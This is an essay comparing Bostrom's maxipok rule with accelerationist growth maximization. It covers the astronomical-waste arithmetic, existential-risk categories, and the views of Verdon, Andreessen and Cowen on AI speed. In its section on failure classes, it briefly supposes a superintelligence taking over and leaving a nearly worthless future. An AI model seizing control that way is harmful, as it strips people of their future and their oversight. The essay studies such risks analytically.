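# Maxipok versus growth maximization: how one vast future yields opposite attitudes to AI risk

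## The size of the future and the two rules drawn from it

Maxipok and growth maximization are two rules for deciding how fast humanity should develop powerful technology, especially artificial intelligence. Both start from the premise that humanity's descendants might reach trillions of stars, that almost all the energy of those stars is now unused, and that a civilization that used it could hold far more life and achievement than all of history so far. Anything that affects whether or when that future arrives therefore looks enormously important.

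The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed maxipok, concludes that people should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or something about as final), even if that means a long delay. Accelerationists conclude that people should maximize growth in technology, energy use and output as early as possible, because they see delay as the main danger. When applied to AI, maxipok usually leads to caution and growth maximization to haste.

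Both conclusions appear in one short paper, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom first points out that bringing space colonization forward by a single second would seem to do more good than almost any charity could. He then argues that a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total well-being they produce) should still put safety ahead of speed. The accelerationists of the 2020s ended up near the conclusion he rejected, that speed should come first, though they argue from thermodynamics and economics rather than from his arithmetic.

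### Counting the lives

Bostrom wanted to know how many people fail to exist because humanity has not yet colonized its neighbourhood. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and puts the number of its stars at roughly 10¹³, or ten trillion. With the energy of one star, he supposes, an advanced civilization could run 10⁴² computer operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ per second, perhaps fewer. If a computer that carries out a brain's operations thereby has a mind, the rest is multiplication and division:

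10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per brain = 10³⁸ minds

That many minds could run at the same time. Give each a life of a hundred years, and 10³⁸ lives go unlived for every century that colonization comes later, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ per second. (The quotient is nearer 3 × 10²⁸, but a factor of three is nothing here.)

The inputs vary in quality. The star count is a rough astronomical estimate. The 10⁴² figure is the least reliable because it assumes advanced molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery built to atomic precision, and Bostrom's source is an unpublished 2002 manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", computers that would use a star's entire energy output. The brain figure is also a guess, but an error there could help Bostrom's case, since each star could support more minds if a brain needs less computation than he assumes.

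The 10³⁸ figure also depends on a philosophical assumption that isn't among the numbers multiplied to get it. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on Bostrom's idea, states that consciousness, and whatever else about a brain matters morally, must depend on how the brain's parts function together and not on what they are made of. Someone who rejects this assumption should count zero lives in the computers rather than reduce the 10³⁸ by some percentage.

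Bostrom also offers a second figure that doesn't depend on simulated minds or star-powered computers. If an average star could sustain ten billion (10¹⁰) biological humans, somewhat more than Earth holds today, the supercluster has room for 10²³ people, and each second of delay forgoes over 10¹³ lives. The figure still assumes that people settle about ten trillion stars, and Bostrom supposes the ten billion per star without deriving it. He also mentions, but doesn't rely on, a much higher estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which assumes that a civilization could make productive use of all the energy now running down in the supercluster.

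The three estimates of lives lost per century of delay are 10²³, 10³⁸ and 10⁴⁶, so the highest is 10²³ times the lowest. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. This is a better answer than it sounds, because he compares delay with extinction by the fraction of the future lost to each, and the number of lives per star cancels out of that fraction.

All these figures are rates of lives lost per unit of delay. A decade later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gave totals for what would be lost if the future never came. A billion people living on Earth for the billion years that it may remain habitable would make 10¹⁶ lives. Settling the accessible universe would allow at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life or, with minds in computers, 10⁵⁴ years, equal to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The smallest total is the most useful for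 a sceptic because it assumes only that people remain on a habitable Earth, without space travel or minds in computers.

Writers on the subject often run the rate and the total together. The EA Forum entry recommends keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay and using "astronomical stakes" for the loss from failure. The distinction is worth the trouble, because a good part of the quarrel between caution and haste is about which of these losses a given decision actually affects. (One cannot get from Bostrom's total to his rate by division, incidentally. His rates cover one supercluster and his largest totals cover everything reachable.)

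### From a number of lives to a reason for acting

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or drastically and permanently destroy its potential. "Earth-originating intelligent life" can include more than *Homo sapiens*, so a future in which humans gradually turned themselves into something else need not be a catastrophe, and might be a very good outcome. The definition also counts permanent stagnation, which accelerationists dread, as a catastrophe, even if civilization survived but remained forever far below the technology it could have had.

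Bostrom weighs such risks by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. With stakes this large, even tiny probabilities matter a great deal. With the cautious total of 10¹⁶ lives, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) gives an expected gain of 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. He repeats the calculation with 10⁵² lives, allowing only a 1% chance that this figure is correct and cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He reports a gain worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, but his inputs multiply to 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times more. An error this large doesn't affect his point, which is probably a reason to be somewhat wary of the reasoning.

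This arithmetic has moral force only if the value of lives adds up. Bostrom assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and that the lives in question would be worth living. He thinks the conclusion still holds if these assumptions are loosened somewhat, including by "some degree" of discounting for time, but the discount must be small. At a steady 1% a year, a life 5,000 years from now keeps about 10⁻²² of its value, and most of the cosmic future lies much further off.

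The most divisive assumption is about who counts. On the impersonal view, possible future people count as well as those alive now, so a good life that never begins is a loss. On the person-affecting view, only effects on particular people matter, so failing to create someone is not a loss. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the future lives it prevented would add nothing to the harm.

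Bostrom's formulation of the person-affecting view includes people who will exist later, but he explains in a footnote that in practice it covers roughly the people alive now. Almost any large decision changes which sperm fertilizes which egg, so different policies lead to different people being alive in 2150, and hardly any of them are better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who holds this view can still care about colonizing the stars, but mainly because someone alive now might benefit, which gives speed an importance it lacks on the impersonal view.

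Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks today. Longtermists often cite Bostrom's numbers, which get most of their persuasive force from the impersonal view. One can be a longtermist without accepting any of his particular estimates, because most versions of the case would hold with the 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, or with considerably fewer.

### Energy as the measure

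Accelerationists tend to describe the same cosmic future in watts, using the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised it in 1964 while working out what sort of alien civilizations radio telescopes might detect. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), Verdon, a physicist and the best-known founder of effective accelerationism, explains the levels as his movement understands them. A Type I civilization uses as much power as all the sunlight that falls on Earth, a thousand times or more what humanity uses now. A Type II civilization uses the entire output of the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a Type III civilization uses the output of a whole galaxy. The scale is logarithmic, and each step multiplies energy use by billions.

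Both sides are counting the same unused resource, so their figures are easy to reconcile at first. Kardashev estimated that the Milky Way has about 10¹¹ stars. Bostrom's figure for the supercluster is 10¹³, a hundred times as many, so the civilization he imagines there could use a hundred times the energy of a Type III civilization.

But energy use can grow without conscious experience. A galaxy full of machinery in which nobody experienced anything would reach Type III and, on Bostrom's way of counting, would be worth nothing. Verdon knows that his measure leaves experience out and regards this as a merit. In a 2026 interview on Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he calls the capture of free energy (energy available to do work) a much better measure of progress than pleasure or pain, arguing that physics can define free energy but not suffering. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's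 founding text, by beff, dismisses the worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence on the grounds that conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage and outcompete unconscious ones. If that is right, energy use and conscious life will grow together, and it hardly matters which one we measure. But this is a large empirical assumption, and the text offers no evidence for it beyond a general appeal to thermodynamics.

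### Who holds which rule

Bostrom, who wrote both papers at Oxford, favors caution, as do many longtermists. A good number of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was named as a retort to that movement. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", Verdon's pseudonym. He and a handful of other online writers, including one called bayeslord, wrote the early texts. According to the founding notes, e/acc is committed to civilizations that capture energy at ever larger scales, most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and e/acc has no special loyalty to biological life.

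Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, is the movement's most prominent ally. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) puts the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the head of a list of "patron saints" and includes "existential risk" among the names of what he calls a campaign of demoralization against technology. He wants life to spread to the stars, but his connection to the cosmic premise is looser than Verdon's. He gives a figure of 50 billion people or more before humanity moves on to other planets. By Bostrom's cautious estimate, five of the Virgo Supercluster's ten trillion stars could support that many. Most of Andreessen's case concerns prosperity on Earth and deaths that AI could prevent fairly soon, and someone could accept nearly all of it without considering how many people might live beyond Earth.

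Émile Torres, a critic of both effective altruism and e/acc, writes in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023) that the two would be so close together on a map that from five steps back they would seem to occupy the same spot. Torres finds the biggest difference in how dangerous each side takes advanced AI to be. That may account for most of the disagreement, but the two rules also differ, both in what they say and in how precisely anyone has defined them.

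Bostrom's 2013 paper states a decision rule called Maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he grants that other moral ends exist. One can still apply it to particular choices.

Growth maximization has no canonical statement. The nearest thing is Verdon's advice in the Manifold interview to "follow the Kardashev gradient", which means finding the action open to you that does most to move civilization up the Kardashev scale. This decision rule is incomplete because a gradient shows only the steepest way up from the current position, not whether there is a cliff further along. An earlier e/acc post, which Fridman reads aloud to Verdon, instead lists four goals: more energy, growth in population and the economy, artificial general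 intelligence, and travel between planets and stars. The post calls these goals interdependent, which leaves open what to do when they conflict. Verdon describes e/acc to Fridman as a very thin framework that others are free to develop into more opinionated versions.

He tells Hsu, however, that he aims to maximize how long civilization holds together, and that he measures success by energy capture. Taken literally, this aim is closer to maxipok than to growth at any price, since a civilization that grows fast and then destroys itself has not lasted long. Andreessen holds that everything good comes from growth, and wants intelligence and energy to increase each other without limit. He gives no probabilities for the ways this could fail.

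Accelerationists have set out their views in manifestos and interviews rather than as decision theory, so any version of their rule precise enough to compare with maxipok has to be reconstructed from several writers. The fairest short version is probably to choose whatever most increases and speeds up the growth of technology, energy use or economic output. No accelerationist has endorsed this wording, and Verdon, at least, might want to add something about survival.

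## Maxipok: maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

Bostrom has published maxipok twice, eleven years apart and in nearly the same words. It first appeared in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which describes some twenty ways humanity's prospects could go permanently wrong, from engineered viruses to badly programmed superintelligence. The paper's last piece of advice is to "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where "okay" covers anything that avoids existential disaster. Bostrom meant the rule to help set priorities. He thought people tend to put their moral effort into projects that feel good, and that work on existential risk offers little of that reward because the disasters aren't hurting anyone yet.

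Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the start of existential risk studies as a unified field to this paper. They trace its outlook to totalist utilitarianism, on which more good lives make a better world, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to grow beyond their biological limits. The transhumanism is easy to miss in the rule's wording, but in 2002 Bostrom counted it as a disaster if humanity never became "posthuman", meaning a society of beings with far greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives.

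*Astronomical Waste* supplied the main argument for the rule a year later, though Bostrom doesn't use the name there. When he brought the name back in 2013, he narrowed the rule's scope slightly, from "moral action" to "impersonal moral action". He also dropped his description of maxipok as "a kind of satisficing rule", though it was accurate. To satisfice is to accept anything good enough instead of holding out for the best, and someone who follows maxipok tries to maximize the chance that the future is good enough, regardless of how far it exceeds that threshold.

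### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's 2003 argument starts much as an accelerationist's might. He grants that the lives lost to delay look like a case for "the greatest possible urgency of technological development".

But the calculation so far leaves out the chance that colonization never happens. People can realistically cause or prevent delays of years or decades, while galaxies last billions of years. A delay therefore loses only a small fraction of the future, while a catastrophe loses all of it. Bostrom estimates that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

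He doesn't show his working, but it takes one line. Suppose that the future would last a billion years and that each year of it would be worth the same. One percentage point more chance of getting that future is then worth

1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

and a delay costs that much only if it uses up 10 million years itself.

The exact figure is higher, for two reasons. First, galaxies last longer than a billion years. With five billion, the average stellar lifetime that Bostrom assumes in his 2013 paper, the figure becomes 50 million years. Second, a delay loses nothing in the cases where civilization destroys itself anyway. Suppose waiting would cut the risk from 20% to 19%. Going ahead at once gives an 80% chance of a billion years, or 800 million years in expectation. Waiting gives an 81% chance of whatever time is left, which is better until the wait exceeds about 12.3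 million years.

The figure matters because real choices about technology involve far shorter delays. It assumes that the wait is otherwise harmless, which would be hard to defend over ten million years, with wars and asteroids threatening a civilization that still had only one planet.

By 2013 Bostrom was calling a delay of several million years "brief". He reasons that, because nothing travels faster than light, a new technological civilization would need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources it could eventually reach, so its early activity contributes little to the total. It might even do best to save most of its energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would use less energy. In his view, the civilization's early priority is to get onto a track that leads to good use of those resources.

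Bostrom overstates his case when he writes that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of colonization outweighs any effect on its timing. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk by one chance in a trillion justifies a delay of only about nine hours, so a project that achieved this by delaying colonization for a year would not be worthwhile. He also calls reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians and sums up their whole doctrine as "Minimize existential risk!" This is a reasonable approximation when a choice changes the risk by an amount anyone could hope to detect.

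Bostrom accepts a strange consequence of this view. He argued in 2013 that saving a billion lives almost certainly matters more for its indirect effect on existential risk than for the lives themselves, and he didn't claim to know whether that effect would be good or bad. His argument is for people who take the impersonal view. He adds that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance safety against speed, a case he returned to in 2026.

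### Four kinds of failure

How much caution maxipok calls for depends on what counts as failure. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom sometimes writes about the probability that colonization eventually occurs and sometimes about existential risk, as if the two were equivalent. They are not quite equivalent, because a civilization could settle every star in the supercluster and still create very little value with them.

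In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, names taken partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends. He developed an improved scheme in *The concept of existential risk* (2011), and the four classes in the 2013 paper are based on whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity". He defines this as productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. A mature civilization does not have to use all its powers, as long as it could readily develop them.

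In this scheme, human extinction means that intelligent life from Earth dies out before reaching maturity. It counts as a catastrophe even if another intelligent species could evolve afterwards, because that species might lack whatever is worth preserving about people.

Under permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse for good, collapse and recover repeatedly, or level off not far above its current state. Bostrom finds the endless cycle hard to believe because its cause would have to bring down civilization every time without ever killing everyone. A permanent plateau would need something like a stable world regime that blocked new technology, perhaps using universal surveillance and drugs that control behavior.

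Flawed realization means that humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and can't be corrected later. Bostrom's example is a world in which machine intelligence has replaced biological intelligence and isn't conscious. He also includes futures that begin well but are bound to decay. Machine minds might compete until only what made them more competitive survived, or rival colonizers, growing about as fast as possible, might burn up the resources of the cosmos in a race to get ahead of one another.

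The remaining class, subsequent ruination, covers a civilization that reaches maturity in good condition but is later ruined. Bostrom largely sets it aside, because people today can do little about it beyond avoiding the other kinds of failure. A civilization with many colonies, superintelligent advice and few dangerous inventions left to make should also be hard to destroy. If it achieves a good part of its potential and lasts until the universe runs down, he counts that as an existential success.

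The scheme has some odd results for AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) notes that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. A superintelligence might take over and create a nearly worthless future while keeping some humans alive. That would be an existential catastrophe. Conversely, if AI replaced humanity and filled the stars with excellent lives, intelligent life from Earth would have survived, and Bostrom's definitions would give no reason to call the result a failure, though many people who fear AI would want a rule that did.

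Whether an outcome counts as flawed realization or subsequent ruination depends on what is valuable, while extinction and stagnation are matters of fact. Two people who apply maxipok to identical forecasts can therefore disagree about what to do. Bostrom points out that even if a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished for, humanity could still wish for the wrong one.

What counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on whether the loss is defined as one of potential or of expected value, a question the philosopher Hilary Greaves raises in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If a world slides into a dictatorship from which it could still escape but probably won't, it has lost most of its expected value but perhaps none of its potential. The catastrophe has then already happened under the expected-value definition, but not under the other.

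### Standing still and getting clear

Because permanent stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe, nobody can satisfy maxipok by halting technology for good. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that without technology, the chance of avoiding existential disaster is nil, because never developing it would itself be the disaster. This is true by definition. The definition counts a future as a catastrophe even if it contains the 10¹⁶ lives of his most cautious estimate, so long as people live them at roughly today's level of technology. Someone who would be happy with a billion years of quiet life on Earth should therefore reject the definition.

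In his 2013 paper, Bostrom explains the point by comparing humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time, until wind and weather destroy it, and it can coast in space for a very long time. In midair, it's burning fuel that will soon run out. A pilot who throttled back until the rocket just hovered would stay up a little longer and then crash. It's better to burn fuel faster for a while and escape Earth's gravity.

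An accelerationist could accept this picture as it stands. But Bostrom adds that the analogy is limited, because engineers can calculate the best rate for a rocket to burn fuel, while nobody has solved the corresponding problem for civilization. Humanity will need more technology, better coordination and more insight into how to use its powers, and he warns that acquiring some technologies before we have enough coordination and insight could be fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a weapon that anyone could make cheaply, and against which there was no defense, would be a black ball. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they hadn't required rare and expensive fissile material.

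A pause is compatible with all this as long as it ends, but the powers needed to enforce it might outlast it. Bostrom concedes in a note that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world's population would itself bring serious existential risks, including permanent stagnation under a totalitarian regime. In 2002 he thought crunches, roughly his earlier name for stagnation, were much less likely than sudden extinction, but he added that they would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

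At the time, he recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Research on vaccines and sensors, for instance, should stay ahead of research on biological weapons. Superintelligence was one of the technologies he wanted developed early. He wrote that it had its own dangers, but that people would have to face those at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help reduce the other risks.

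Maxipok does not by itself imply that AI should be developed slowly. Someone who follows Bostrom's rule and believes that advanced AI would lower the total risk of existential catastrophe, and that waiting would not make it safer, would have to favor developing it quickly.

Economic growth can qualify in the same way. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013) suggested that broad measures such as growth and education might do as much for the long-run future as work on specific threats. Bostrom replied in an e-mail, which Beckstead published with the post, that maxipok is neutral between direct and indirect methods of reducing existential risk, and that which works best is "an altogether separate question".

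### Maxipok and maximin

Maxipok differs from maximin, the more pessimistic principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejects maximin in both papers because extinction is possible whatever anyone does. His example is a vacuum collapse, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, that might reach Earth at any moment. If every action has extinction as its worst case, maximin gives no reason to make extinction less likely. It favors whatever would go best if the end were near, so Bostrom concludes that under maximin everyone should start partying.

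Maxipok can justify a risky action when the alternative is more likely to lead to existential catastrophe. If launching a technology carried a 5% chance of existential catastrophe and not launching it carried a 10% chance, someone following maxipok would launch it, while someone who insisted on zero risk could accept neither option.

The probabilities here are degrees of reasonable belief on present evidence. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because people in 1945 had some reason for doubt. Research can therefore lower the risk that matters for a decision just by showing that a technology was safe all along.

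Research can also be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. Most of the risk then probably comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. People find such mistakes by trial and error with ordinary hazards, but nobody can try again after an existential catastrophe.

### What the argument requires

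The 10-million-year comparison assumes that the value of lives adds up, but Bostrom needs this to hold only in part. If diversity is part of what makes a world good, extra people may contribute less and less of it, but his conclusion still holds as long as some significant component of value keeps growing with the number of people. The value could be meaningful relationships or noble character instead of pleasure.

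Time discounting weakens the argument more. At 1% a year, an endless future weighs only as much as a hundred undiscounted years, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. Even a discount of one part in a million per year cuts this to about 10,000 years, though that is still far longer than any delay now under discussion.

In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom says that infinite values and extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems for theories based on expected value, but he does not try to solve them there.

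People who reject utilitarian sums can still have reasons to avoid existential catastrophe. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that deserves loyalty, and suggests that each generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. These are good reasons, and many readers will find them more appealing than the arithmetic. But loyalty to a project doesn't determine how many years of delay a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth. Bostrom acknowledges that the priority of existential risk may vary substantially between moral theories.

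### What the rule leaves out

Even for a convinced utilitarian, maxipok is only a rule of thumb. Applying it means classifying every possible future as either OK or not OK and looking only at the chance of an OK one. This ignores all differences among OK futures, including when they begin, how good they are and who gets to enjoy them.

Maxipok can favor a policy with much lower expected value. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 100, and a future worth 60 still counts as OK. One policy gives a 90% chance of the future worth 60, and another gives an 89% chance of the future worth 100. Maxipok favors the first policy, even though its expected value is 54 and the second policy's is 89.

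Maxipok can also give no weight to nearer events. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Taken literally, maxipok implies that the 99% war would be no worse than peace if the survivors were certain to recover and reach a good future. In reality they might not recover, which gives a follower of maxipok a strong reason to prevent such a war, but the billions of deaths would not be part of that reason. Bostrom could hardly accept this as the whole of morality, and he doesn't have to, because he calls maxipok a rule of thumb.

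Maxipok also doesn't distinguish between failures. It puts a billion comfortable years on a technological plateau in the same category as extinction next week. Bostrom does allow that one existential catastrophe might be better than another, and that one might even be beneficial if it prevented something worse.

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom says the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. If many middling futures are about equally plausible, one needs "a more complicated calculation". He leans towards the two-outcome view, partly because extinction is clear-cut and partly because many reasonably good civilizations might improve over time until they approached the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the two-outcome assumption Dichotomy and argues against it.

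One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of that paper, replies that a heuristic can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. This seems right, but the comparison still has to be made. Another commenter gives a practical reason to expect maxipok to do fairly well: the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

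## Growth maximization: why accelerationists treat delay as the main danger

Maxipok ranks actions by their chance of ending in an OK outcome, while growth maximization ranks them by how much they speed up growth. Its advocates differ on what should grow. Verdon wants civilization to capture more energy and turn it into more intelligence. Andreessen wants material abundance. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who is not part of e/acc, wants the highest rate of economic growth that a society can sustain, and is the only one of the three whose rule includes survival.

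Fortune (2023) summed up Verdon's movement as arguing that pushing technology forward "at nearly any cost" is the only ethically justifiable course. The main problem with this position is that "nearly" implies a limit without defining it. Bostrom estimates how many years of delay a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify, but neither Verdon nor Andreessen offers a comparable figure.

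### Verdon: energy and intelligence

Verdon set out his version with bayeslord in the 2022 founding notes, which he posted under the name beff. He thinks thermodynamics favors whatever captures more energy, and he urges people to help that tendency along. A reader commenting on the notes compared him to a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe" and her body will feed the soil. The comparison is fair, since a tendency in nature is not by itself a reason to want its result. But Verdon's case for urgency doesn't depend on the physics if one grants that more intelligence is good.

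The case then goes roughly like this. Most free energy lies beyond Earth, and people aren't yet clever enough to get at it. In the 2026 Manifold interview, Verdon points out that humanity lacks the engineers to make Mars habitable. More intelligence would let civilization capture more energy, and more energy would run more intelligence. He multiplies civilization's power supply in watts by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and calls the result the ultimate good. Since AI can raise both numbers, a year without better AI is a year of slower growth in everything he cares about. (His company, Extropic, designs chips that he hopes will yield 10,000 times more intelligence per watt, so he has a stake in the formula, and he admits to being biased.)

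He also has a simple model of discovery, in which each mind working on a problem has some small chance per year of a breakthrough, and the chances add up across all the minds working in parallel. If each mind's chance is one in 10,000 per year, a thousand minds should need about ten years on average, and a million minds about four days. This assumes that the minds work independently and never have to wait for an experiment, which are strong assumptions for nuclear fusion, Verdon's own example.

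In the same model, a million minds would also be quicker to produce inventions as dangerous as the black balls in Bostrom's urn. Verdon answers that better AI can strengthen the systems that worse AI attacks. That works if the defense arrives first. But speeding up every kind of discovery by the same factor doesn't make the defense more likely to arrive first, and it gives people less time to react if the defense is late.

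### Andreessen: abundance and the lives lost to delay

An economy can grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Andreessen thinks that rich societies are losing population and that resource use has sharp limits, and concludes that technology is the only permanent source of growth. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that technology can solve any material problem. On these premises, slowing technology slows everything good.

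Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries, then multiply that by a thousand. Americans use nearly 10 kilowatts each, counting all fuels, so eight billion people at a thousand times that level would use more than 40% as much power as Earth receives in sunlight. Even with the nuclear fission and fusion he favors, almost all of that power would end up as heat, equal to more than half of what Earth now absorbs from the Sun. Earth would become unlivable, so most of the growth he wants would have to happen in space.

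His most direct argument for haste is about people alive now. He says AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls a form of murder. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about six million more people die.

The word "murder" makes this argument easy to dismiss, which is a pity, because regulators do tend to notice the people a new technology kills and overlook those who die for lack of it. Andreessen's example, nuclear power, is a fair one, because countries that didn't build reactors mostly burned coal and gas instead, and coal smoke kills people too.

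But anyone who counts deaths from delay this way also has to count the expected deaths from AI. A one in a thousand chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than the year's delay would cause. To keep his conclusion, Andreessen would have to show that the chance is much smaller than that or that waiting wouldn't reduce it, and he shows neither. The figure of six million also depends on which AI a government delays, since it could hold back the most general systems while letting carmakers improve software that prevents crashes.

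Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while society gets the rest. This is a good reason to encourage invention, because people underinvest in things that mainly benefit others. By the same reasoning, a company that gambled with everyone's survival would bear only a tiny share of the possible loss, so companies are likely to take too many such gambles.

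Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still promotes the manifesto. In January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023). A few months later, George (2026) made a similar argument about human wants on the firm's website, in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. He thinks people fear mass unemployment because they wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. He may be right about jobs, but the fear of extinction doesn't depend on that assumption.

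### Cowen: growth that compounds

Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), which he summarized in an essay for Cato Unbound (2019), makes the most careful argument for maximizing growth. Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and philosophers and economists don't agree on how to weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen argues that the comparison is easy when the difference in wealth is large. Life in Denmark today, for example, is much better for virtually everyone than it was in 1930. If much greater wealth is good, so are the choices that produce it by raising the rate of growth. He adds that the well-being of future people should not count for less just because they live later.

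Compounding does the rest. Take two economies of the same size, one growing at 2% a year and the other at 3%. After 200 years they have multiplied by

1.02²⁰⁰ ≈ 52 and 1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ 369

The faster economy is now seven times as large as the slower one, although the gap after the first year was only 1%. In Cowen's historical example, Americans would have had Mexico's standard of living in 1990 if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly per year since 1870.

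A sevenfold rise in income may not raise well-being sevenfold. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), Cowen says that life could become twice as good and quite a bit longer, but probably not a hundred times better. He also concedes in the essay that utilitarians have only modest reasons to want more wealth once people are comfortable. His own reasons for wanting growth are broader. He values creativity and discovery in themselves, as well as kinder workplaces, and thinks that richer societies have more of all three.

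Compounding is also a poor guide to the distant future. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,550 years, and at 3% it would do so in about 1,040. Efficiency could stretch these dates, but steady exponential growth would still have to end. Once both economies reach the same ceiling, the sevenfold gap disappears, and the faster one's only gain is having arrived earlier, by about 500 years in this example. That would matter a great deal to people living in those centuries, but it is a tiny fraction of a billion-year future.

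Cowen puts two restrictions on his rule: growth must be sustainable, and nobody may violate absolute human rights to achieve it. He says little about what those rights are and describes them as a placeholder, but he does rule out torturing and killing babies for the sake of long-run growth. He also measures wealth more broadly than gross domestic product does, taking leisure and the state of the environment into account. This broader measure is called "wealth plus" in *Tyler Cowen*, an interview in Reason.

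### Selection needs survivors

Suppose that, in the compounding example, the 3% path carried an 85% chance of ending civilization within the 200 years, while the 2% path carried no such risk. The expected size of the faster economy would be 15% of 369, or about 55, compared with 52 for the slower one. Without Cowen's first restriction, a rule that looked only at expected output in year 200 would therefore choose the faster path.

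No accelerationist recommends this. But the goals of energy capture and abundance don't rule it out, because neither includes a separate penalty for catastrophe. Verdon and Andreessen rely mostly on competition to keep civilization safe. They want many people to try many things, and they expect markets to keep what works. Andreessen writes that technology and markets together make natural selection "work for us in the realm of ideas".

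Verdon's notes support this with Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a result from population genetics that relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness among its members. The same arithmetic applies to companies. If half of an industry's output comes from firms growing at 5% a year and half from firms growing at 1%, the average growth rate is 3%. A year later the fast firms make up slightly more of the industry, so the average has risen by about 0.04 percentage points, even though no firm's own growth rate has changed. If every firm had been growing at 3%, the average would have stayed at 3%. This is a sound reason to let people experiment, and a regulator who made all the firms alike would stop the improvement.

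The arithmetic works because the firms that do badly shrink or close while the others carry on. Suppose that a hundred laboratories each run an experiment with a 1% chance of disaster. If a disaster destroys only the laboratory responsible, on average one will fail and the other 99 can learn from it. If a disaster anywhere destroys everything, the chance of getting through all hundred experiments is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Adding competitors helps in the first case but raises the chance of total destruction in the second.

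Hsu, the host of Manifold, put a version of this objection to Verdon. He said cautious people would accept as much variance as possible provided the chance of things going very badly for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because disruptive innovation also comes from extreme and unpredictable events, and suppressing them will freeze the present system in place. He is partly right, since nobody can always predict which experiments will succeed and which will end in disaster. But people can identify some of the dangerous ones. A government can ban work on making a virus more contagious and still leave thousands of laboratories free to compete over vaccines.

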